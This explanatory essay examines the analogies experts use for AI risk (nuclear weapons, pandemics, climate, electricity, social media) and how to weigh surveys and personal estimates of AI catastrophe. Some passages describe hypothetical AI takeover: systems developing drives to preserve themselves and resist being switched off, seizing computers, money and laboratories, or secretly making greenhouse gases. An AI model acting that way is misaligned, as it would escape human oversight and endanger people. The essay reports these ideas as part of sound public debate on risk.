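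Hendrycks and Khoja argue that specialists also misread the comparison, judging MAIM by the conditions of MAD, such as the ability to retaliate, when MAIM relies on striking first. They call the parallel "pedagogical" and say their argument rests on AI's own features. But Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled their proposal's name and abbreviation on MAD and described the proposal as resembling it. Hatz uses MAIM as an example of how nuclear concepts can make a discussion more precise, but in this case the concept led professional strategists to argue about whether MAIM and MAD were alike.

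This evidence shows that the comparison often reaches policymakers without its qualifications, though it doesn't measure what the public believes. An expert can make this less likely by naming the specific lesson, such as that rivals reject plans that freeze a leader's advantage, instead of saying that AI is like the atomic bomb.

The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, hosted more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear policy and national security in Washington on 10 February 2026 to discuss the comparison between AI and atomic weapons. Its report calls the comparison "informative and incomplete". The participants noted that people understand the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons fairly well, while AI's risks are uncertain and spread across civilian and military life. Several objected to Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, because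 doing so hides the fact that the government is not the main builder of AI systems.

They doubted that anyone could create a complete AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system, and thought a model based on the IAEA might not apply. They preferred to begin with small agreements, voluntary commitments by companies and regular talks between experts. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the event, campaigns for strong limits on AI, so the report's doubts are unlikely to reflect the funder's wishes.

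The meeting took place five months before the break-ins of July 2026, and governments may have become more willing to take larger steps since then. But the measurement problem is no closer to being solved. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are still imprecise and often wrong.

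## Which other comparisons are in use, and how can an expert choose well?

People compare AI to many things besides atomic weapons. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies from debates among experts, policymakers and the public, sorted them into five themes, and noted which policy questions each analogy raises.

| Theme | Example | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
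|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Systems that nobody can explain or hold to account |
| How AI works | A "stochastic parrot" | Bias, and mimicry without understanding |
| How people relate to it | Humanity's "mind children" | The duties of a parent |
| What people use it for | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, and proliferation |
| What its side effects are | A pollutant of society | The reliability of information online |

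Weapons of mass destruction also appear in another entry, in questions about terrorism and tracing an attack to its source. So even the nuclear comparison can start two quite different policy discussions.

### How an analogy reaches the law

Maas describes five points at which an analogy can influence what happens to a technology:

1. *Invention.* In the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles.
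2. *Research.* Likening software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to study what code does to people.
3. *The political agenda.* Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines drew attention to the gruesome injuries these weapons cause. The same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
4. *The choice of policy.* In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law and order. People who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.
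5. *The courts.* Artists suing the makers of image generators call these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders prefer to compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would make the training lawful.

It is hard to tell from most of these cases whether the metaphor changed the outcome or suited people who already wanted it. The crime experiment is better evidence because the researchers varied the wording. The wording had a limited effect, though, and most people who read "virus" still chose law and order.

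Maas argues that an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems too lenient. Whether an image generator stores compressed copies of pictures is a question of fact, and if it doesn't, the collage comparison is wrong for every purpose that depends on copying. Maas does warn that an analogy can make a technology seem to have features it lacks.

Some metaphors are so familiar that people no longer notice them. *Metaphors for AI* (2025), an overview of recent research, points out that calling an error a "hallucination" can shift the blame from the developer to the model. The overview found no academic study of the metaphors in AI safety, such as "guardrails". When a headline reported Amodei's warning that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe asked whether we should move to a different path instead.

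### Nuclear winter

Maas's catalogue is mostly about what AI is and does. Experts describing the kind of danger AI poses often use comparisons that the catalogue leaves out.

In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticised the extinction statement of May 2023. They argued that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. They preferred to compare AI to nuclear winter, the cold and famine that soot from burning cities could cause, because the damage spreads from one system to another in ways that are hard to predict. Their examples for AI were disinformation that spreads distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

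This comparison draws attention to chains of cause and effect, and it suggests protecting the systems that others depend on. But a nuclear winter needs a nuclear war to start it. When Carl Sagan publicised the idea in 1983, he concluded that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the number of weapons that could cause one, and disinformation has no such threshold. Nobody can model how distrust could bring down a society in the way climate scientists can model how soot blocks sunlight. The phrase "nuclear winter" will also make many listeners think of billions of deaths, which is the kind of picture Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack wanted to avoid.

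### Pandemics and dangerous pathogens

People who warn about AI often compare it to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A comment on *Analogy bank for AI safety*, an online collection, describes the weeks in early 2020 when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told relatives to stock up on toilet paper sounded crazy. The comparison is about the speed of growth. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month, so a government that waits until the outbreak looks large will act too late.

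Comparing AI to a virus hides what drives AI's growth. A virus spreads unless people stop it, whereas AI improves because companies keep buying chips and training new models. The equivalent of a lockdown would therefore restrict a few companies, not the whole population. Only an AI that copied itself from computer to computer would spread like an infection.

The comparison with biology also suggests remedies. Laboratories handle pathogens under graded biosafety levels, and Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its 2023 policy on them. But the policy researcher David Manheim argued in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, whereas AI could do harm through computers, courts, markets or power grids, few of which were built to withstand such an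 attack. Countries have rules for reporting disease, but when Manheim wrote, it was unclear what AI developers should report or to whom.

Readers replied that pathogens attack crops as well, and that immunologists are far from understanding their own subject. The lack of rules for AI also weakens the comparison less than Manheim thinks, since his list of what AI lacks could serve as a list of what to build. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a stronger warning. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Anyone who, like Javorsky, prefers biological weapons as the model for AI has to account for that record.

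### Climate change

In October 2023 Demis Hassabis said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes his suggestion that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments.

The United Nations has since created such a panel. Its General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Mila announced that Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, lead the panel and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel may describe the scientific consensus but not prescribe policy, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*.

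Comparing AI risk to climate change draws attention to a danger that no country can remove alone, and to the conflict between profit now and safety later. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, uses the comparison to criticise governments. They have spent forty years building a response to climate change, including the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in funding, but have only a handful of underfunded institutes to deal with loss of control over AI. The criticism holds only if the two risks are of similar importance, which is part of what the experts dispute.

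Writers also disagree about whether AI or climate change is the harder problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls AI harder because it moves faster, involves more diverse actors and matters more immediately to competitors. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, points out that billions of people emit carbon while a handful of laboratories build the most advanced AI. The campaigner seems right about who builds the systems, but once a model is public, a very large number of people can use or alter it.

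The same essay describes how climate campaigners adopted 1.5°C of warming as a target. Many people came to see it as a single threshold for catastrophe, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. AI experts could repeat this mistake by predicting a date for superintelligence.

Scientific panels, the remedy that the climate comparison most readily suggests, don't restrain anyone. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the IPCC's first report in 1990. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was much more successful, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes to clear scientific evidence, alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries. But a country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious alternative to switch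 to.

### Electricity

Andrew Ng popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity", and Mollick uses the comparison too. It draws attention to wide use and slow adoption. Factories gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and machines around them, which took decades. The remedies it suggests are mostly economic. The engineer Masoud Makrehchi uses the Industrial Revolution to make a similar point in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), and recommends retraining, wage insurance and stronger competition policy.

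Electricity also killed people, and insurers and engineers responded with wiring codes and product testing, so the comparison doesn't imply that governments should leave AI alone. But it leaves out agency. Electric current doesn't pursue goals, look for ways around a safety switch or help design better versions of itself. An expert who thinks AI will never do these things has to argue for that separately, as Narayanan and Kapoor try to do in their case for AI as a normal technology.

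Makrehchi uses nuclear technology for questions about irreversible harm, the Industrial Revolution for questions about work, and the history of computing for questions about who will dominate the market. This division is sensible because a comparison that helps explain effects on jobs may be useless for understanding catastrophe.

### Social media

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. This comparison emphasises business incentives. Social media companies released a product to billions of people, earned money from their attention and left others to study the effects. The comparison suggests testing products before release, protecting children and giving researchers access to company data.

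The comparison with social media also depends on the claim that social media did serious harm, but researchers still argue about how much it affects teenagers' mental health. A social network mainly passes on what people write, whereas a chatbot writes its own text and an AI agent can take actions.

That last difference has legal consequences. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. As Maas explains, a court might extend some of this protection to a chatbot if it likens the chatbot to a search engine. A court that regards the chatbot as the author of its answers might instead hold the company responsible for them. So an expert who calls AI "the new social media" to demand tougher rules could be helping the companies avoid liability.

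### The case against arguing by analogy

Some writers on AI risk want experts to stop relying on analogies altogether. Their main complaint, made mostly on internet forums, is that people pick a comparison for the feeling it produces. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, once repeated on a podcast the idea that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but tear your face off as an adult. The critics ask why she didn't choose a golden retriever, which would have suggested, on equally little evidence, that AI will stay friendly. The chimpanzee example shows that an animal can turn dangerous even if people treat it well, but it gives no reason to expect this of AI.

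These critics accept analogies as illustrations, and as evidence when someone has collected all the relevant cases, including the ones that don't support the argument.

Even a comparison that is literally true can mislead. According to *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), "stochastic parrot" is accurate in that a language model learns by reproducing the statistical patterns in its training text. But the phrase also suggests that the model can only repeat what it has read, which doesn't follow.

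The usual reply is that newcomers need something familiar to start from. In the discussion of Manheim's essay, one reader argued that nobody can explain anything without analogies. Even "AI runs on computer chips" makes listeners think of other things that run on chips, which helps in some ways and misleads in others. Manheim still wanted experts to drop sweeping comparisons in public, but he accepted narrow ones, such as saying that AI is advancing exponentially and that Covid showed the need to intervene early. He strongly opposed saying that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are".

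The same reader asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different. The question has no answer until someone specifies what to compare, such as their anatomy or their taste in films. This is a good argument for narrow comparisons. It applies to the critics too, because calling an analogy "unhelpful" is as vague as calling it "helpful" unless someone says what the analogy is for. An analogy can explain a claim about AI, but the evidence for the claim has to come from AI itself.

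### Four tests for a public comparison

The cases above suggest four tests:

1. *Name the respect in which the two things are alike.* "AI is like a pandemic" could refer to the speed of growth, the number of deaths or the need for international reporting.
2. *Give the main difference.* This means the difference that matters most for the claim. If the claim is about exponential growth, it matters that companies drive the growth of AI, but not that AI isn't alive.
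3. *Separate severity from probability.* An event can be as bad as a nuclear war without being as likely.
4. *Argue for the remedy separately.* The likeness between chatbots and social media can support both stricter rules and legal immunity.

Maas suggests also asking what other comparison would have fitted the same feature of AI. An expert who likens AI's cascading effects to a nuclear winter could have chosen a financial crisis, which would suggest larger reserves and emergency stops. If changing the comparison changes the remedy, the expert hasn't yet given a reason for the remedy.

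Word order also matters because editors shorten quotations, as a headline writer did with Bengio's comparison. "AI needs international treaties, as nuclear weapons did" is harder to shorten in that way.

### Rewriting "AI is like nuclear weapons"

The statement "AI is like nuclear weapons" fails all four tests. A speaker might mean at least three things by it, and would need to add something different for each. Each version below takes about twenty seconds to say.

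The first is about the possible scale of harm:

> AI could one day kill as many people as a nuclear war, for example by helping someone design a new virus. No AI has done anything close to that, and experts disagree about how likely it is. We know what nuclear weapons can do because two of them destroyed cities.

This version adds one way the deaths could happen and includes the caveat that the evidence is weaker than for the bomb. Speakers with their own estimate of the probability can give it, as long as they say it is theirs. The statement contains no recommendations, so the speaker still has to say what governments should do and why it would help.

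The second is about competition between states:

> The United States and China each fear falling behind in AI, as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear weapons, so neither wants to slow down alone. But this time private companies are building most of the systems, and an AI that nobody could control would also threaten the country where it was built.

If both governments believe that an uncontrolled AI would harm its maker, each may prefer restraint as long as the other is restrained too. This differs from the simplest model of an arms race, in which each side is better off arming whatever the other does. The governments would then need ways to trust and check each other. But they may not believe in the danger, and President Trump has called it a hoax.

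The speaker also needs evidence that the rivals are as close as people assume. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was. The speaker should also make clear that they are describing the rivalry, not recommending it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, warns that framing AI as an adversarial race between great powers serves no nation's people.

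The third is about the need for inspection:

> Governments should be able to check how companies train the most powerful AI systems, as international inspectors check nuclear plants. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but nobody can yet measure how dangerous an AI system is, so AI inspectors might have to begin by counting chips.

This claim needs the most support because it proposes a remedy. The speaker has to explain what counting chips would reveal, who would let the inspectors in and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The nuclear precedent shows that rival states can accept intrusive inspections, but inspectors of AI would work mostly in private companies.

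For that reason, an expert who wants permanent outside evaluators in AI companies, as Amodei proposed, might do better to compare these companies to banks. American regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. The expert should also mention that examiners were already there before the 2008 financial crisis.

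## How much weight should the public give to experts' estimates of catastrophe?

When Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, he was reporting how strongly he believes it will happen. There are no past cases of civilisations building advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. Statisticians call such a number a degree of belief and usually explain it with a bet. Someone who is 10 percent sure of an event should find a prize that depends on it about as attractive as the same prize for drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. This explanation works less well for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize.

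An estimate like Hubinger's is decent evidence that someone who knows the technology well does not think it is safe, but poor evidence that the right figure is 10 percent rather than 1 or 50.

### Why nobody can score the numbers yet

A weather forecaster's percentage is also a degree of belief, but other people can check it. If the forecaster is any good, it rains on about 30 percent of the days that had a 30 percent forecast. Researchers often use the Brier score:

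score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Over hundreds of days, the average score separates good forecasters from bad ones.

Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. Survival is also weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent, roughly the figure *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists for Yann LeCun. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely to be right and humanity survives the decade, the observer should still give the pessimist a 47 percent chance of having had the better estimate.

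People can score forecasts of nearer events. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was mostly right for five tests of skills that matter in AI research. Three-quarters of the same forecasters put the chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction, above 10 percent. Their record is a reason to listen to them on how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show that they know what a much better AI would do to people.

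The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, collects specific predictions from AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and checks them as their dates pass. In spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article calls this the best attempt its writers know of. Their own answer to whether AI will kill us all was that nobody knows. Their second-best answer was "probably not", though they still found the odds worrying.

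### One percentage, several events

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone making such an estimate to at least define the event and the period, and to state the evidence and assumptions behind the number. The paper also distinguishes a catastrophe from its lasting consequences. A disaster could kill millions without ending humanity's prospects, and people could lose control of their future through gradual changes in institutions, without any disaster.

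Popular lists of experts' "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, leave out most of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano at 46 percent. He gave that figure in 2023 as the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of most humans dying in that period at 20 percent. The same list has Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has him at about 50. Both figures have some basis, because Hinton has said that his own view is above 50 percent and that he gives a lower number out of respect for experts who disagree.

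The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event it describes. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent per century would be about 1 percent per decade, while 10 percent per decade would add up to about 65 percent over a century. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when it first appears, so this arithmetic doesn't describe their view. But it shows how much an estimate's meaning can change when a headline writer cuts "within a decade".

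### What surveys of researchers found

The survey that journalists cite most, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is now three years old. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15 percent of those they had invited. They asked some of them how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The respondents disagreed widely. The psychologist Julian Kauk reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90 percent of those answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

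Estimates changed with how the question was asked. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, the median was 10 percent. This was higher than the median for AI advances in general, which is inconsistent because loss of control is only one of the ways such advances could cause extinction. In a different survey, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

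Many people probably use "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts had asked about extremely bad long-run outcomes in 2016 and 2022 too, and the median was 5 percent in all three rounds, even though AI had changed greatly over that time.

Estimates also depend on who gives them. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about extinction are not typical of the public, and the 15 percent of researchers who fill in a long questionnaire about AI may not be typical of their field. Estimates also vary with professional background. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, differed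 by roughly a factor of ten on the risk of extinction from AI.

Newer surveys ask different questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

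| Survey | Who answered | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Field, 2025 | 111 experts | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% agreed that people overstate those risks |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | 272 experts | For 18 of 24 risks, more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years; 49% expected AI's long-term effect to be good |

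None of these surveys repeated the 2023 question about extinction, so they can't show whether researchers have become more worried about it since. In the Delphi study, which has the most alarming-sounding result, the experts' examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion, so it would meet the second. The Cybernews sample is so small that its margin of error would be about nine percentage points even if it were perfectly random.

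*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends surveying the same experts repeatedly, so that a change in the results shows that people have changed their minds and not just that different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel, called LEAP. Its first report shows how easily readers can misread a survey result. The institute asked panelists what share of them would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The average answer was 23 percent, and the institute presented this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics complained, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

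Readers who ask a chatbot for a second opinion will mostly get the experts' estimates again. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers vary far less than researchers' answers do. Kauk thinks they probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, which might reflect better judgement or only different training.

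### Tools and agents

Field studied why experts' estimates differ so much and found two clusters of beliefs. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. These experts tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second group sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

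The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety theory. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal.

Field suggests that better explanations might change sceptics' minds. That may be true, but people who find a theory far-fetched don't usually study it, so their scepticism could also explain why they know less about it. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme in which he did the research. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than the other respondents.

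### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander had the same disagreement in 2026. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience vote reward put-downs and that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI told to make paperclips that uses human bodies as raw material.

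He first argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also argued that the scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report. He conceded that he had underestimated both language models and the recklessness of the companies releasing them. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints.

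Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. In 2022 Gary Marcus had pointed out that the models at the time could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker doubted that bigger models would fix such failures, but GPT-4 fixed them. Alexander also cited research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He argued that intelligence can be compared even if it has several dimensions, just as a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has several dimensions.

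Alexander clearly has the stronger argument here. Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would keep getting more intelligent, and it has kept doing so. But the argument shows only that AI will become more capable. A system designing a lethal virus might still have to wait for cells to grow, and greater ability doesn't by itself produce a wish to rule. Alexander's estimate of the risk depends on further claims, and AI's success at mathematics is weak evidence for them.

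In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a reply from November, Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at one in three in one essay and one in five in another. He also made fun of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, because the year it gave as most likely was then six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the passage Pinker quotes makes clear that in the scenario AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 but does not kill people until mid-2030.

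Pinker and Alexander disagree less about policy than about the probability of catastrophe. Pinker wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander also wants more safety research, but he would add international agreements to slow AI down.

### Which expertise does an extinction argument need?

An argument that AI will kill everyone has several steps, and no single profession covers them all.

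| Step | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
| Companies build AI far more capable than people | Machine-learning researchers |
| The AI pursues aims that its makers cannot correct | Machine-learning researchers |
| It gains control of computers, money and laboratories | Computer security specialists |
| It finds a way to kill everyone | Biologists, physicists, climate scientists |
| Governments and armies fail to stop it | Political scientists, emergency planners |

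Differences in the probability of each step produce larger differences in the overall estimate. If a catastrophe requires four steps and each has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is 24 percent. At 30 percent each, it is less than 1 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into four parts and calls the experts' overall estimates "guesstimates".

Hubinger's expertise covers the first two rows. Marcus complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would have to happen through, and Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, agrees. The usual reply is that a superintelligent system would know more biology than any biologist, so human experts can't say what its limits would be. This may be right, but the argument for the fourth step then depends on a very strong version of the first. Biologists have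 the opposite weakness, because they may judge the danger by the AI they use today.

Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, he thinks people mistake predictions of extinction for quantitative forecasts, when they are "better understood as prophecies". He says each prediction contains critical assumptions that nobody can test. In 2025 he and his colleagues examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if, among other things, it aimed to do so, controlled physical systems and could keep running without human maintenance.

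Readers have drawn different conclusions from that study. The Los Angeles Times columnist stressed that every route needs human action and that anyone attempting one would face serious obstacles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out that RAND set aside nuclear war only because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people could still die. It adds that RAND found the climate route plausible because an AI might secretly produce very potent greenhouse gases, and it questions the assumption that an AI could do this but couldn't make more warheads.

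Vermeer's criticism is fair, but it also applies to confident denials. An estimate of 0.01 percent rests on untestable assumptions just as much as one of 10 percent, and his own team wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out". His method is more useful than either number because it shows what a biologist or an engineer could check.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Another objection concerns who counts as an expert. The linguist Emily Bender has lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, quotes her and argues that journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best and hardly asked where their numbers came from. When Hinton told BBC Newsnight that an estimate of 10 percent was not unreasonable, the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the AI industry has imposed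 the whole narrative, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

He is right about the interviewers, but his account of the story's origin is weaker. Wiener and Good described the danger in the 1960s, when there was hardly any AI industry, and Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI.

Others go further and call the warnings advertising. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. Companies seeking enormous valuations need investors to believe their technology is enormously powerful, and a warning that AI could end civilisation implies that it can also handle everyday work. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* says more bluntly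 that most of the people who predict doom carry on building AI, and its writer suspects that they want the public to ask only how to build it, not whether to.

The newsletter Big Technology replies that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". Politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the companies needed to grow fast before selling shares to the public. The newsletter adds, however, that people who speak out can gain personally through podcasts, book deals and jobs in campaign groups.

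According to Reuters and the Financial Times, a leaked copy of Anthropic's share prospectus warns that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". The Los Angeles Times columnist wondered whether this was "doom-bragging", but it is at least as likely that lawyers wanted the warning included. American companies that sell shares have to disclose important risks, and investors can sue over an omission. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what anyone believes, which makes it hard for either side to use.

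It is also hard to explain Hinton's and Bengio's warnings as a sales pitch for chatbots. Hinton left Google in 2023, Bengio has spent his career at a university, and neither needs Anthropic to have a high valuation. Both still have interests, since they have reputations to defend and Bengio now runs a non-profit that works on safer AI. Financial interest can also lead experts to reassure the public. LeCun was working for Meta when he called the fear of an AI takeover ridiculous.

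In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the warnings can be sincere but wrong, a possibility they think most people have overlooked. They complain that everyone seems to assume the people raising the alarm are geniuses, and asks only whether they are good or evil. This is the most useful of the criticisms because it leads listeners to look at the evidence again.

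### Declining to give a number

Big Technology also calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" and says a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Talking Points Memo compares the exchange of estimates among AI researchers to a late-night conversation in a dormitory. Both have a point about false precision. If experts can't distinguish 5 percent from 20, they could give a range.

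A government without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe still has to decide whether to allow the next, more powerful AI system. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. On expected costs alone, the rule is worth having if the probability of the disaster is above 2 percent. A minister who rejects it is acting as if the probability were lower. Officials need to judge only whether the probability is above or below 2 percent, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Extinction is harder to treat this way because people disagree about how to value the loss.

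### Individual estimates and collective assessments

The main alternative to lists of personal estimates is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations.

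The report gives no overall probability of extinction. It goes through the risks one at a time, describing the evidence and where experts disagree. The first edition, published in January 2025, recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable of causing a loss of control. It recorded wide disagreement about the following years, with some experts finding loss of control implausible and others likely. Readers learn less about how frightened the writers are than they would from Hubinger's post, but much more about the reasons for their fear.

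A report like this is a better guide than any one person's number, because specialists from several fields have checked one another's claims. But the second edition came out five months before the break-ins of July 2026, which changed several experts' minds, and a text that so many people must accept will tend to be cautious. Its chair, Bengio, is also not neutral. He has said that the companies' present course is like "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to IBTimes Australia, and he also helps to lead the UN's new scientific panel. The report's open account of the disagreement suggests that his opinion has not kept out other views, but this would be easier to believe if one of the two bodies had a different chair.

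AI panels could borrow a method from climate scientists. In the IPCC's reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and the authors separately state how confident they are in the evidence. An AI panel could say with high confidence that a particular kind of cyberattack is likely, and also say that its members have low confidence in any estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Does campaigning cost scientists their credibility?

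Bengio's two roles raise the question of whether scientists who campaign lose the public's trust. The best evidence comes from other fields. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist. In some versions he only described a finding, and in others he called for a policy. His credibility was about the same in nearly every version, including those that called for action on climate change or limits on coal plant emissions. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. So which policy scientists support may matter more than whether they campaign, and an AI researcher who asks for inspections may risk less credibility than one who asks for a ban.

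Taking sides between parties seems to damage trust more. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. When Floyd Zhang later told some Americans about the endorsement, Trump supporters trusted the journal much less, and Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. President Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax, and Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, so scientists who warn about it may find it increasingly hard to avoid looking partisan.

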